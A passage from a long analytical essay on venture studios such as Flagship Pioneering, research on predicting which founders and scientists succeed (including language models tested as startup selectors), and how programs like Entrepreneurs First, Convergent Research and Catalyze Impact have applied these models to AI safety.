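Moderna also shows that keeping early spending low can cost more later if the company succeeds. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania had discovered how to stop cells from reacting violently to foreign mRNA. Flagship worried that Rossi's method wouldn't work without their discovery, but it reportedly offered less than $100,000 for a license and then walked away. Moderna's first scientist, Jason Schrum, spent five months alone in a basement testing about 80 modified molecules. In 2017 Moderna paid $75 million plus royalties for the license. Flagship's caution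 was still reasonable in 2010, when nobody knew whether mRNA drugs would work or how much the patent would cover.

### What happens when a company struggles

Flagship can close a numbered project quietly, but a named company with its own staff and chief executive is harder to close. One alternative is to merge it with another company. Laronde, which received the $50 million in 2021, was developing a ring-shaped form of RNA that would make a protein for longer. Two years later it merged with another Flagship company, Senda Biosciences, which had raised $143 million on its own, to become Sail Biomedicines. Sail has since cut 12 jobs, leaving 125 employees, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flagship-backed Sail Biomedicines lays off staff following review of organizational structure*.

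Flagship did this again in October 2026, when it combined Etiome, Cellarity and Empress Therapeutics into Etcelera. The new company uses AI to predict which drugs will work in people. Its chief executive, Adrian Rawcliffe, told Wu (2026), in *Flagship blends three biotech startups to form Etcelera*, that each of the three "had a piece of this puzzle". Rawcliffe came from outside and previously ran the biotechnology company Adaptimmune.

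He may be right, and a merger can save useful science from a company too weak to continue alone. But these two mergers turned five companies into two, and none of the five appears as an outright closure. A count of the companies Flagship has created would not show this. An investor would want to know how much money went into all five and what the remaining two are worth.

Other Flagship companies have also cut staff. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship-founded Tessera plans to lay off 90 employees in March* reported that Tessera, which develops genetic medicines, planned to lay off 90 people from March 2026. The drug company Regeneron had agreed shortly before to invest $150 million in cash and equity. The vaccine company Apriori Bio cut 15 of its 36 staff as it moved from building its technology to developing products, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flagship-backed Apriori Bio lays off employees,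 shifts focus to pipeline development*.

Layoffs show that Flagship's early tests remove only some of the risk. A laboratory experiment can show that a molecule does what its inventors hoped, but not whether the drug will help patients or whether investors will pay for the years of trials needed to find out. Layoffs don't show that an idea was bad, though, since many drug companies change their staff as they approach clinical trials.

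### Flagship's turn to AI

Lila Sciences is a recent success, at least with investors. It combines AI with robotic laboratories that design and run experiments and learn from the results. It spent three years inside Flagship before launching with $200 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Scientific 'superintelligence' firm Lila launches with $200m*. Goodwin (2025) announced that Lila completed a further $350 million round in October 2025 at a valuation above $1.3 billion. By June 2026 it was in talks to raise about $2 billion more at a valuation of roughly $8.5 billion before the new money, according to Sacra, though the terms were not final. Newsroom America reported that on December 1 Amazon committed up to $100 million to a program that will use Lila's laboratories to look for new materials.

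Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, is one of its founders rather than an outside hire, and he had already cofounded other Flagship companies, including Tessera and Generate:Biomedicines. Flagship's method can evidently develop leaders as well as ideas. Lila's value rose rapidly during a period of great enthusiasm for AI, so it will take sales and scientific results to show how much of that value lasts.

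In October, Flagship Pioneering (2026) launched another AI company, iris labs, to work on human wellbeing. The following month the firm committed £100 million to a London laboratory that will create companies built around AI. It expects partners to contribute another £500 million but has not named any, according to EconoTimes' *Flagship Pioneering Commits Initial £100 Million to London Company-Creation Lab*. The laboratory will be its first dedicated unit for creating companies outside Massachusetts.

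A few companies again account for much of the visible value. At the end of March 2026, Flagship's holdings in five US-listed companies were worth $1.16 billion, according to Blarkad's *Flagship Pioneering, LLC* (2026). Two-thirds of that was in one new holding, apparently Generate:Biomedicines, and about another fifth was in Moderna. The list excludes private companies such as Lila, so it is weak evidence about the whole portfolio.

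### Learning to found companies as an employee

Flagship's scientists can see several ideas fail in a year, whereas a first-time founder usually tests one at a time and may spend years on it. Fortune (2023) reports that many of these scientists work for both Flagship and its startups, and that the firm recruits many of its scientists from Harvard and MIT. Avak Kahvejian, a partner since 2011, told PharmaVoice that he works on several companies at different stages and switches between them hour by hour.

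Flagship Pioneering's *Can Breakthrough Innovations Be Made Systematically?* explains Afeyan's belief that pioneering is best done by teams and that people can learn it. The London laboratory plans to apply this belief by recruiting and training a first group of about 50 people, including scientists and operating staff, but it has not announced any companies for them to build. So even Flagship chooses some people before it has an idea. Unlike Entrepreneurs First, Flagship employs them, so they can drop a bad idea without losing their jobs.

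That security makes it easier for Flagship's scientists to be honest about an experiment. They can report that a project has failed and start another, whereas Castillo's fellow founders at Entrepreneurs First treated even weekly reviews as pitches. But Flagship's employees are still under some pressure to defend an idea, because they also want promotions and the prestige of launching a company.

Employees give up ownership in exchange. Flagship calls itself the principal founder, funder and owner of its companies, which leaves a smaller share for everyone else. Suppose a founder would own 40% of an ordinary startup after its first investment, while a chief executive hired by a studio gets 5%. The studio's company would have to be worth eight times as much on average for the two to expect the same payoff.

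Critics of venture studios argue that terms like these put off the strongest founders. Someone with an excellent idea and good access to investors has little reason to give most of the company to a studio, so the studio may be left with people who couldn't raise money themselves. Founders may also work less hard on someone else's idea, as Boss and colleagues suspected their students did.

Bancel's story answers part of this objection well. He had an important job and was not looking to start a biotechnology company. Afeyan's idea persuaded him to do something he probably would not have done otherwise, and because he had rejected Afeyan's earlier offers, he in a sense chose this one. The studio had also paid for the first experiments, so he could join without first spending years looking for a project. A 5% share of a company with $50 million in funding may be a better offer than 40% of one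 that never gets started.

Biotechnology founders often give up much of their company even without a studio, because drug development needs so much money before there is anything to sell. A software founder has more to lose by joining a studio. If two people can build a prototype in a few months, it's hard to justify giving a studio most of the shares for supplying the idea.

The criticism is stronger for people like Rossi, who have an important discovery and want a say in what happens to it. Flagship made him an academic cofounder, but Bancel ran the company. That arrangement suits a professor who wants to return to the laboratory, whereas a scientist who wants to lead would do better with a fellowship such as Activate's.

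### How good is the evidence for studios?

Flagship says that 25 of its companies have gone public since 2013, equal to about one in five of the 118 it had launched by late 2025. That share is impressive, but biotechnology companies often go public to raise more money for research. Moderna was worth about $7.5 billion when it listed in 2018, and two years later it still had no product on the market. The share also excludes most of the explorations and prototypes that Flagship dropped.

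FMO's figures for African studios have the same gap, and Coelsch-Foisner and colleagues' study doesn't show whether studios earn better returns than other investors. Much of the remaining evidence comes from studios and their trade groups, which benefit from favorable results and rely on members to report their own failures.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could add up everything a studio spent over several years, including salaries and abandoned projects, then compare its companies' eventual returns on that spending with those of ordinary venture funds that invested in the same field at the same time. They would need to wait a decade or more in biotechnology, and include enough studios that one success like Moderna couldn't decide the result. Fortune doubted in 2023 that Flagship could easily repeat that success, because few companies will ever get a boost like the one the pandemic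 gave Moderna.

### When the idea can come first

The model works best when one group can test an idea and another can take it over without losing much. For example, whether an mRNA molecule makes a particular protein in a mouse doesn't depend on who will run the company. A prospective leader can also learn a great deal from the result, and patents let the institution keep some of the value if the original scientists leave.

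Some research ideas are much harder to hand over. A scientist may begin with a vague suspicion, try an experiment and use the result to decide what to do next. Someone else could have all the notes and still not know which result to pursue. Hiring a leader after six months of such work would probably mean starting again, because the leader's judgment is a large part of the project.

An alignment funder could use Flagship's approach for projects like those on Convergent's maps of missing tools, such as software that many researchers need or a dataset for testing whether AI systems behave differently when nobody is watching. Staff could build a rough version, ask likely users to try it and recruit a leader if those users kept using it. The approach would poorly suit developing a new theory of why AI systems behave differently, because the funder would first need to find someone capable of developing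 it.

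## Predicting who will succeed, and measuring whether support helps

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program, and 20 of them would go on to found something important. The selectors have a good test, which identifies 60% of those 20 and rejects 90% of everyone else. They admit 12 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980 applicants. About 11% of the 110 people they admit succeed, and they turn away eight who would have.

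The test has raised the success rate from 2% to 11%, but most of the people it admits still fail. Unsuitable applicants far outnumber suitable ones, so even a 10% error rate admits many of them. For half of those admitted to succeed, the test would have to identify the same 12 future successes while rejecting nearly 99% of the other applicants. Better applicants would also help. If 100 of the 1,000 were future successes, the same test would admit 150 people, and 60 of them (40%) would succeed.

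Researchers have tested judges, questionnaires and AI models on similar problems, and few do as well as the test in the example.

### Judges in Nigeria and Ghana

In 2011, the Nigerian business plan competition YouWiN! drew almost 24,000 applications from people aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a firm. After a first screening and a training course, about 4,500 submitted detailed plans, which averaged 13,000 words. Twenty judges who knew Nigerian business scored the anonymized plans out of 100, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. About 1,200 applicants won grants averaging almost $50,000. The top scorers won automatically, and the organizers drew 720 of the winners at random from the remaining semifinalists.

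McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, examined how more than 2,000 of these firms were doing three years later. They studied winners and non-winners separately so that the effect of the grant wouldn't make the judges seem more accurate than they were. The judges' scores didn't predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores did employ more people, but they had also received larger grants, and the link weakened once the researchers controlled for grant size.

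Simple facts about the applicants did somewhat better. One was their score on the Raven test, 12 puzzles that measure abstract reasoning. Among firms that didn't get a grant, this score alone correctly predicted in 67% of cases whether the firm would be operating. Making the same guess for every firm would have been right in 59% of cases. Machine learning methods that could use 566 pieces of information about each applicant were right in 60% to 66% of cases.

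A talent investor cares most about the few best firms, and these were hard to find too. When McKenzie and Sansone used the judges' scores to pick a tenth of the firms, the picks included 13% to 16% of those that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits. Picking at random would find 10%. Picking with the Raven test or the statistical models typically found about 20%, and one model found a third of the largest employers. But each comparison included only about 21 top firms, so the difference between 15% and 20% is about one firm.

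Being male and in one's thirties also predicted success. A program that selected on sex would discriminate and would exclude people whose firms may have done worse for reasons unrelated to their ability. The models still predicted success better than the judges did when McKenzie and Sansone removed age and sex.

These results don't show that the first screening was useless, because the study leaves out the people rejected at that stage. The judges also never met the people they assessed. *Identifying Gazelles* (Fafchamps and Woodruff, 2014) found that judges in Ghana who did meet applicants had some ability to predict growth. The researchers invited owners of small firms to enter a competition, and 140 of the 335 applicants reached a panel of three or four consultants and business owners. The panel read a short plan, listened to the owner for 15 minutes and asked questions for another 15.

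Firms whose panel score was one standard deviation higher grew 0.16 standard deviations faster over the next two years. That would move an average firm to about the 56th percentile for growth. A survey of the owners' reasoning, education, management practices and access to credit explained slightly more of the variation in growth than the panel did. Adding the panel score to the survey explained another 1.6 percentage points of the variation.

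The Ghanaian panels were mainly good at spotting weak firms. When Fafchamps and Woodruff excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of firms, the panel's ratings no longer reliably predicted growth among the rest. The judges also disagreed a lot, with the most and least favorable ratings of the same owner about 1.2 standard deviations apart on a typical panel. An applicant's result could therefore depend heavily on which judges were on the panel.

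The judges in Ghana may have predicted better because they met the applicants, or because the Ghanaian firms were all operating already, so judges could ask about real customers and accounts. Most of the Nigerian applicants wanted to start a new firm. Someone interviewing a 25-year-old who has no company and no idea for one has less evidence to judge by than either group of judges had.

### Judging an idea without meeting its founder

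At MIT's Venture Mentoring Service, a free advice program for people starting companies, staff write a short, standardized summary of each new venture. The summary describes the idea but gives little information about the founders. On average, more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives read it and decide whether to offer to mentor the venture. They volunteer for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about.

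Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, used the number of interested mentors to predict the success of 652 ventures. The founders never learned this number, and each venture started with two to four mentors however many had volunteered. Popular ventures therefore got little more help or encouragement than unpopular ones. This avoids a problem in most studies of investors' judgment, where the ventures investors choose also get more support, which may itself help them succeed.

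About 22% of the ventures eventually had regular sales. A one-standard-deviation increase in mentors' interest raised that chance by 3.8 percentage points, to about 26%. The whole effect came from research-intensive fields such as medical devices, energy and hardware, particularly from ventures that had patents or grew out of academic research. Mentors' interest did not reliably predict sales for consumer apps and business software. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, reports the same difference between fields among 537 ventures.

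Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and from mentors without doctorates. This doesn't mean that expertise makes someone a worse judge. Most mentors were outsiders to any given field, and averaging many independent opinions cancels out individual quirks much better than a panel of three can.

This is awkward for programs that choose people before ideas, because in the fields where outsiders could judge ventures, they did it from a description of the technology, which a talent investor doesn't have. A research funder might get better forecasts by asking applicants to describe a few things they would build, then sending the descriptions without names to 30 readers. But having sales is a modest standard of success, and the study can't show whether the mentors could identify the most important ventures.

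### A record of success

The clearest sign that a founder will succeed is having succeeded before. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of venture-backed American companies, and counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so. All else equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for those whose previous company had failed.

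The 22% figure doesn't support the popular idea that founders learn a lot from failure. Those who fail and then persuade venture capitalists to back them again are presumably among the more impressive founders who failed, and they still did no better than beginners. They may have learned something useful but found it harder to attract staff and customers.

Some of the advantage of past success seems to come from a talent for timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again, which suggests that their timing was not just luck. Gompers and colleagues also think that reputation helps. Engineers and customers are more willing to commit to someone who has already built a successful company, which makes another success more likely.

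Gompers and colleagues also found that companies backed by top venture firms did better only if their founders had no earlier success. Those firms may be better at choosing unproven founders or better at helping them. Either way, an investor's skill makes a difference when founders are unproven, and Activate and talent investors mostly look for such people. Their selectors therefore can't use earlier success, the best available predictor.

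Youth is a poor predictor of a founder's success. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used US administrative records on companies and their owners, and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were 45 years old on average. The result was similar in high-technology sectors. A program that recruits mainly recent graduates may have good reasons, such as their willingness to live on a small stipend, but most of the big successes have come from older founders.

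### AI models as selectors

Language models can read thousands of applications cheaply and might notice patterns people miss. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 9,000 anonymized profiles of startup founders, mostly American. Each profile gave the founder's education, jobs and earlier ventures up to the point of starting the company. A founder counted as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or went public for more than that. Unsuccessful founders had raised between $100,000 and $4 million and had no comparable result within eight years.

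| Model | Share of its picks that succeeded | Share of all successes it found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 16% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17% | 59% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 69% |

The models differed mostly in how many founders they picked. DeepSeek-V3 picked only about 42 of the 9,000, 24 of whom succeeded, and missed 786 other successful founders. Gemini-2.5-Flash found more than two-thirds of the successes, but it picked around half of all founders, and its picks succeeded only slightly more often than the 9% rate for the whole set. GPT-4o had the best combined score, on a measure that gives extra weight to avoiding wrong picks.

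Chen and colleagues' conclusion that several models outperform leading venture firms goes further than their evidence. They raised the success rate in the test to 9% to make the results more stable, but the real rate for such startups is about 1.9%. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rate when only 1.9% of founders succeeded, about 7% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% for top venture firms and 3.2% for Y Combinator. But those firms can invest only in companies that come to them and accept their money, and nobody knows which of the 9,000 founders they would have chosen from a list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

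A program that tests an AI selector on its own well-known alumni could also easily mistake the model's memory of them for good judgment. Before the researchers removed identifying details, a model with web search could name 77% of a sample of successful founders from their career histories alone, and afterward it could still name 15%. GPT-4o's hit rate fell from 46% on the original profiles, which already omitted names, to 29% on the anonymized ones.

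All nine models are now old. Stronger ones may do better, but they would still have only the same few lines about schools and jobs to work from. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) ran over 120 experiments to try to predict success better from the public half of the profiles. Most of the predictive power came from one rule, which was to pick anyone who had previously sold a company or taken one public. Founders with no such exit succeeded 8.5% of the time, those with one 23%, and those with two 60%. Adding 28 carefully designed measures of a founder's career improved on this rule only slightly.

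However, 84% of the successful founders had no earlier exit, and Ihlamur found almost nothing in their records to distinguish them from the founders who failed. In the final test on 4,500 new profiles, the system picked 224 founders, of whom 73 succeeded, and missed 332 others who succeeded. A prestigious degree did not predict success by itself. The founders it picked who failed had attended more prestigious universities, on average, than those it picked who succeeded.

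Ihlamur overstates the case in arguing that no more predictive information can be extracted from the career data, since two other methods have scored higher on the same benchmark, one of them by nearly a third. But even the best of these methods misses most successful founders. Ihlamur lists the quality of the idea, the team and the timing among the missing information, but the idea and the team don't exist yet when a talent investor chooses someone.

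### Do reviewers and citation records pick out good scientists?

Research funders have a longer record of predictions to check. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 funded grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The relationship held after controlling for the applicant's earlier papers, grants and institution, so reviewers seemed to find information in the proposals that wasn't in the CV.

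Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, because NIH now funds few proposals below that level. Within this group, the scores were poor at distinguishing productive grants from unproductive ones.

The two results are compatible. A researcher with data on 100,000 grants can be confident of a small average difference, but that difference would barely help a committee choose between two strong proposals. Reviewers can tell a good application from a mediocre one, but much of their work is ranking the good ones. ARPA-E's program directors regularly overruled these rankings, and Goldstein and Kearney found that early results were not consistently worse when they did.

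Both studies measure the success of grants by papers and citations, which may come more easily to a famous laboratory than to an unknown one. Neither study can show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. Most of the scientists already had laboratories, so the reviewers were predicting whether a research lead would continue to do well, which is much easier than predicting who could become one.

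A scientist's earlier papers may predict success better than a proposal does. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. They explain this with a model in which a paper's impact is Q × *p*, where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. Given equal luck, a scientist with a Q of 3 writes papers with three times the impact of those by a scientist with a Q of 1.

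If the model is right, a funder should consider a scientist's whole record and not overweight one celebrated paper, which may owe more to *p* than to Q. It also means that someone in their thirties with a high Q and no famous result yet is a better bet than they appear. But luck varies so much from paper to paper that estimating Q takes many papers, and a new PhD has only a few.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) challenged the idea of a constant Q. Sinatra and Wang, who had worked on the original model, also worked on this study. It found that a scientist's few best papers tend to come close together, during a period of unusually good work that can begin at any point in a career. A funder who relies on an old record may therefore be funding someone whose streak has ended.

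Q is calculated from citations, so it includes anything that steadily helps a scientist get cited, such as a well-known university, a fashionable field or a gifted collaborator. A scientist who left to start a new group would lose some of these advantages. Q also doesn't measure skill at hiring or at deciding what ten other people should work on, which is where Convergent Research's founders had the most trouble.

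### What money and training change

A program that chose people no better than a lottery could still be worthwhile if its support helped them enough. The Nigerian competition is the clearest example, because chance decided who received most of its grants. After three years, 94% of the winners had an operating business, compared with 58% of the non-winners. These figures include some firms that won on their scores, but the scores didn't predict survival, so this probably makes little difference. McKenzie's earlier analysis of the random winners alone found that the grants also raised sales, profits and employment.

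The program worked even though the judges were poor at predicting which applicants would succeed. A grant of $50,000 does a lot for a small Nigerian firm, and many of the applicants probably couldn't have borrowed that much.

Fafchamps and Woodruff also tested training by offering half of their 140 finalists a five-day course, followed by specialized classes and, in some cases, individual consulting. They chose participants by lottery, with better odds for those the judges had rated highly. Fourteen months after the training ended, it had produced no measurable growth, and the trained firms were, if anything, more likely to have stopped earning revenue. But only 43 of the 70 owners had attended any of the specialized classes, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

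*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (González-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) compares cash alone with cash plus training at Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator that attracts founders from many countries. All participants got money and office space, and some also won places in an entrepreneurship school with mentoring. The program ranked applicants by score and accepted those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly the same, so a sharp difference in their later results must be mostly due to the program. The same comparison works for entry to the school.

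Founders who got only the cash and the office did no better than those who had narrowly missed out, but those who also entered the school did significantly better. Differences between the applicants may explain why this seems to conflict with the Nigerian result. People who can move to Chile to start a technology company may have other sources of money, and lack contacts and advice instead. The method measures the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, so it doesn't show how much the program helped its strongest applicants.

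González-Uribe and Reyes (2021) used a different source of luck in *Identifying and Boosting “Gazelles”*, a study of a small Colombian accelerator. The program assigned judges to applications at random, and some judges gave higher marks than others, so one firm could be admitted and an equally good one rejected because of the judges they drew. By comparing such firms, they could separate the effect of the accelerator's help from the effect of its choice of participants. They found that the help substantially increased revenue, and that firms with more potential benefited most.

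In Colombia, choosing well and helping well reinforced each other, but they don't always. McKenzie and Sansone point out that a government should want to fund the firms that will gain most from a grant, which may not be the firms that will do best. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of success alone and 85% with support, while another has 5% alone and 20% with support. An investor would rather own shares in the first. A philanthropist gets three times as much for the same money from the second, because support raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points instead of 5, though the program's published success rate will be lower. This is why Activate's rule against projects that are already doing well makes sense.

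None of these programs closely resembles a talent investor or an FRO, and most of the firms were small. Still, the studies give some reason to doubt that a stipend and workspace are enough, particularly for applicants who could get money elsewhere.

### Interview, trial or lottery

Fafchamps and Woodruff draw on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued that expert judgment deserves trust only when the outcome is reasonably predictable and the expert has had long practice with quick feedback. An interviewer at a founder program gets plenty of practice, but the outcome is mostly unpredictable, and feedback takes years for accepted applicants and never comes for rejected ones.

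The results from the Ghanaian panels suggest using interviews only to remove the weakest applicants. Among the rest, small differences in interview scores are mostly noise, so it isn't worth spending time on whether someone ranks 14th or 19th. A short reasoning test and several independent readers cost little and could add information. A program that uses such a test should check the scores against its own results, because the test did little to predict results among the Nigerian firms that won grants.

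A paid trial can reveal things that no interview does. In a variation on the first example, the selectors admit 110 people, 12 of whom will succeed, and pay them all for a three-month trial. The trial screens out a quarter of the future successes and 80% of the others, leaving 29 people, nine of whom will succeed. If the selectors instead skipped the trial and raised the pass mark on the entrance test until only 29 people got in, six or seven of them would succeed, assuming test scores follow the usual bell curve.

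| | People in a trial | People fully funded | Future successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, no trial | 0 | 110 | 12 |
| Stricter test, no trial | 0 | 29 | 6 or 7 |
| Original test, then a useful trial | 110 | 29 | 9 |
| Original test, then a useless trial | 110 | 29 | 3 |

A stricter test loses successes because it sets a higher threshold on the same weak evidence, so someone who interviews badly has no other way to show promise. The trial gives the selectors new evidence. If each participant received £6,000, the living-cost grant in Clifford and Bentinck's London program, 110 trials would cost £660,000 plus staff and space. If full funding costs £250,000 a person, the 29 awards come to £7.25 million. The grants would add 9% to that total, and the trials would bring in about 40% more successes. At Activate's $300,000 per fellow, 110 trials would cost $33 million, far too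 much to spend on choosing 29 people.

In the last row, the trial gives the selectors no useful information, so they in effect keep 29 of the 110 at random. They end up with only three successes and would have done much better using the stricter test. No study described here directly compares a paid trial with an interview, so the case for trials depends on how closely the trial resembles the later work and how soon good work can be distinguished from bad.

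The MIT results suggest that a trial is likely to beat a panel for consumer apps and business software, where experts couldn't judge ideas from a summary but customers can try a rough version within weeks. A short trial reveals less about a new medical device, and expert readers have some idea which of those proposals are promising. A program in such a field might do better to spend its money on more reviewers, or on one decisive experiment per applicant, than on stipends for a large cohort.

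Whichever method a program uses, it could test whether its support helps by admitting some people by lottery. It would accept the clear favorites, reject the clearly unsuitable and draw names from the group in between, where its judgments are weakest. It would then track the lottery's winners and losers equally carefully. Comparing their outcomes would show what the support achieved, and comparing those outcomes with the selectors' scores would show whether the selectors could predict who in this group would succeed. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, a program would need about 200 winners and 200 losers, more than most of these programs could collect in several years. Several programs could reach that number sooner by pooling their borderline applicants and agreeing beforehand on what counts as success.

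## What happened when these models were applied to AI safety

Entrepreneurs First and Convergent Research have both applied their methods to AI safety, and newer programs such as Catalyze Impact use some of the same techniques. These programs are much too small for the kind of analysis economists did in Nigeria and Chile, and none of them admitted people by lottery. But we can see who joined, what they set out to build and how some of them fared.

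### A cohort for defensive technology

In 2023, Clifford advised the British government on setting up the AI Safety Institute, then helped lead the negotiations for that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. When he returned to Entrepreneurs First, he asked himself what he could do in the private sector. His answer, announced in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024), was a small London cohort for people who wanted to build defensive technology.

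"Def/acc" is short for defensive acceleration, the idea that people should speed up technologies that protect against other technologies. Clifford argues that society can respond to a dangerous capability by restricting it, which he calls blunting the spear, or by building better defenses, which he calls strengthening the shield. He considers better defenses "close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation. This overstates the case, because some defensive tools also help attackers. An AI system that finds security flaws for software owners to fix would also help criminals break in.

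His announcement lists five questions for founders, about cyberattacks by terrorists, pandemics, human agency, a shared sense of reality, and a world with millions or billions of AI agents. None of them covers how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so the cohort was mainly about AI resilience from the start.

The program began in September 2024 on the firm's usual terms. Clifford ran it himself and promised to advise every team it funded. Microsoft offered the startups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

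In an exception to the firm's normal rules, Clifford said he would take a very small number of teams that were already building something and invest in them at the start instead of after 12 weeks. This makes sense in a small field, where someone with a serious plan may already have a partner. But it means the firm invests without first watching the team work, which is its most informative test. Success by one of these teams would also be poor evidence that the firm can turn individuals into founders.

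No list of the cohort's companies is readily available, so it's unclear how many work on AI safety. One venture it supported is TamperSec, founded by Jonathan Happel. TamperSec is developing a secure box that fits around existing AI servers. If someone tampers with the hardware inside, even at the scale of nanometers, the box deletes a secret key that the hardware uses to prove it is genuine. This could make it harder to steal an AI model, and might one day help countries check that others are following an AI treaty.

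Catalyze says that it, Entrepreneurs First's def/acc program, Impact Academy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all helped TamperSec. All four could fairly list TamperSec among their successes, so adding up the ventures that AI safety programs claim would count some of them several times. It would also be very difficult to work out how much each organization contributed.

Entrepreneurs First later hosted a much smaller experiment. Two of its interns, Prince and Josh, organized an AI security hackathon in two weeks, at first without the firm's explicit permission. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, co-hosted it and provided most of the money. The organizers called it "security" instead of "safety" to attract more people. Each team had to build something that contributed to safety and could become a company large enough for venture investors.

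More than 160 people registered for about 30 places. The interns called the most promising of them and applied the firm's criteria for founders. For a couple of days they feared their standards were too high, and they filled the places only after contacting more people on LinkedIn. Having only two weeks' notice probably made it harder to find enough people who seemed like founders. A dozen teams then worked for over 12 hours, and three shared £2,000 in prizes. A day like this can show who builds quickly, but it is a much weaker test than 12 weeks of looking for a partner and customers.

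### Starting with a missing tool

One of the five teams in Convergent Research's UK residency wanted to build hardware for governing AI. ARIA described the team's goal as verifiable systems that would use hardware to ensure AI safety. When the teams pitched in London in December 2025, the program for Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* listed this team's topic as "Hardware for trustworthy AI".

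ARIA funded the ecology and brain-mapping teams instead. It linked each winner to research areas it already supports, so the hardware team may have lost because it suited those areas less well, or because the other proposals were better. There is no readily available record of whether the team found another funder. The residency included only one AI team, so that team's rejection is very weak evidence about whether FROs suit AI safety.

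Convergent evidently still thinks they do. In 2026 it advertised for someone to build a portfolio of FROs and similar projects on AI resilience, at a salary of $200,000 to $350,000. The advertisement, Convergent Research's *AI Partner*, gives the new partner "extreme latitude" to choose the projects. Within six months, the partner is expected to write a plan for the portfolio and help at least one founder or team turn an early concept into something a donor could fund.

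The advertisement describes the field as much bigger than the safety of AI models and names six areas: defense against biological threats, provably secure software and machines, ways to keep public information reliable, independent evaluation and monitoring of AI, governance of computing power, and economic modeling. Alignment research is not among them, and five of the six could succeed without making any AI system better aligned. Evaluation comes closest, because researchers can't tell whether an alignment method has worked without measuring whether the system does what its developers intended.

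This follows from how Convergent chooses projects. A better detector for new viruses would easily meet its criteria, but a theory of how an AI system acquires its goals would not.

Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, also starts by finding a problem that nobody is working on. *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* describes how Atlas then drafts milestones, lines up early funders and finally recruits an expert to take over. Atlas rejects the label of venture studio, but Flagship Pioneering follows much the same order. Atlas argues that many of the skills needed to start an organization are needed only once, so a specialist shouldn't have to learn all of them.

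One of its examples is software security, where programmers could use AI to prove that a program has no flaws instead of using it to hunt for them one by one. They would first need a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. The proof would show only that the program matches the specification, so an error in the specification could leave a dangerous flaw in place. Atlas's chief executive is designing an FRO with Convergent to build tools that generate and check specifications.

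Early in the project, Jason Gross ran experiments that suggested current AI was good enough to make progress. Atlas had apparently found someone capable of starting an organization, but he left to start his own company, Theorem Labs. That may still be good for software security, but it shows that a program that begins with a problem can't count on keeping the person who understands that problem best.

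### Catalyze Impact and its 11 organizations

Catalyze Impact's incubator is closer to Entrepreneurs First, but it admits only people who want to work on AI safety. It looked for technical researchers, people with experience running organizations, and all-rounders. Applicants needed either a preliminary research plan or a willingness to work on someone else's.

In the program's first phase, in November and December, participants worked together online on small projects to find out whether they would make good cofounders. At the end, each pair decided whether to continue, and Catalyze decided whether to take them. Those who went on to the second phase spent January in London building their organization, with advisers, introductions to funders and a stipend if they asked for one. People probably learn more about each other by collaborating on research plans than in a 48-hour business sprint,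 though they still have little time to see how a partner handles a disappointing result.

Longterm Wiki reports that the pilot had more than 200 applicants. Catalyze introduced 11 organizations in early 2025. Seven listed a single founder, which is surprising for a program meant to help people find cofounders. Some of these founders had colleagues. Live Theory, for example, sought funding for about four researchers and developers who already spent much of their time on its projects. But the matching seems to have produced fewer founding teams than one would expect from the program's design.

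The organizations were also free to choose their legal form. Seven were nonprofits or expected to be, three were companies, and Catalyze doesn't classify the remaining one in its description. Several of the nonprofits were considering whether they could make money later.

Before the pilot, Catalyze set targets in Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* by which donors could judge it. At least 30% of the organizations, or four of the 11, were to raise more than $1 million each within a year. But when the organizations introduced themselves, ten said how much money they wanted, and only TamperSec asked for over $1 million. Anchor Research, which studies how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks, wanted $50,000 to $200,000. Either the target was too ambitious or most of these founders had much smaller plans than Catalyze had hoped.

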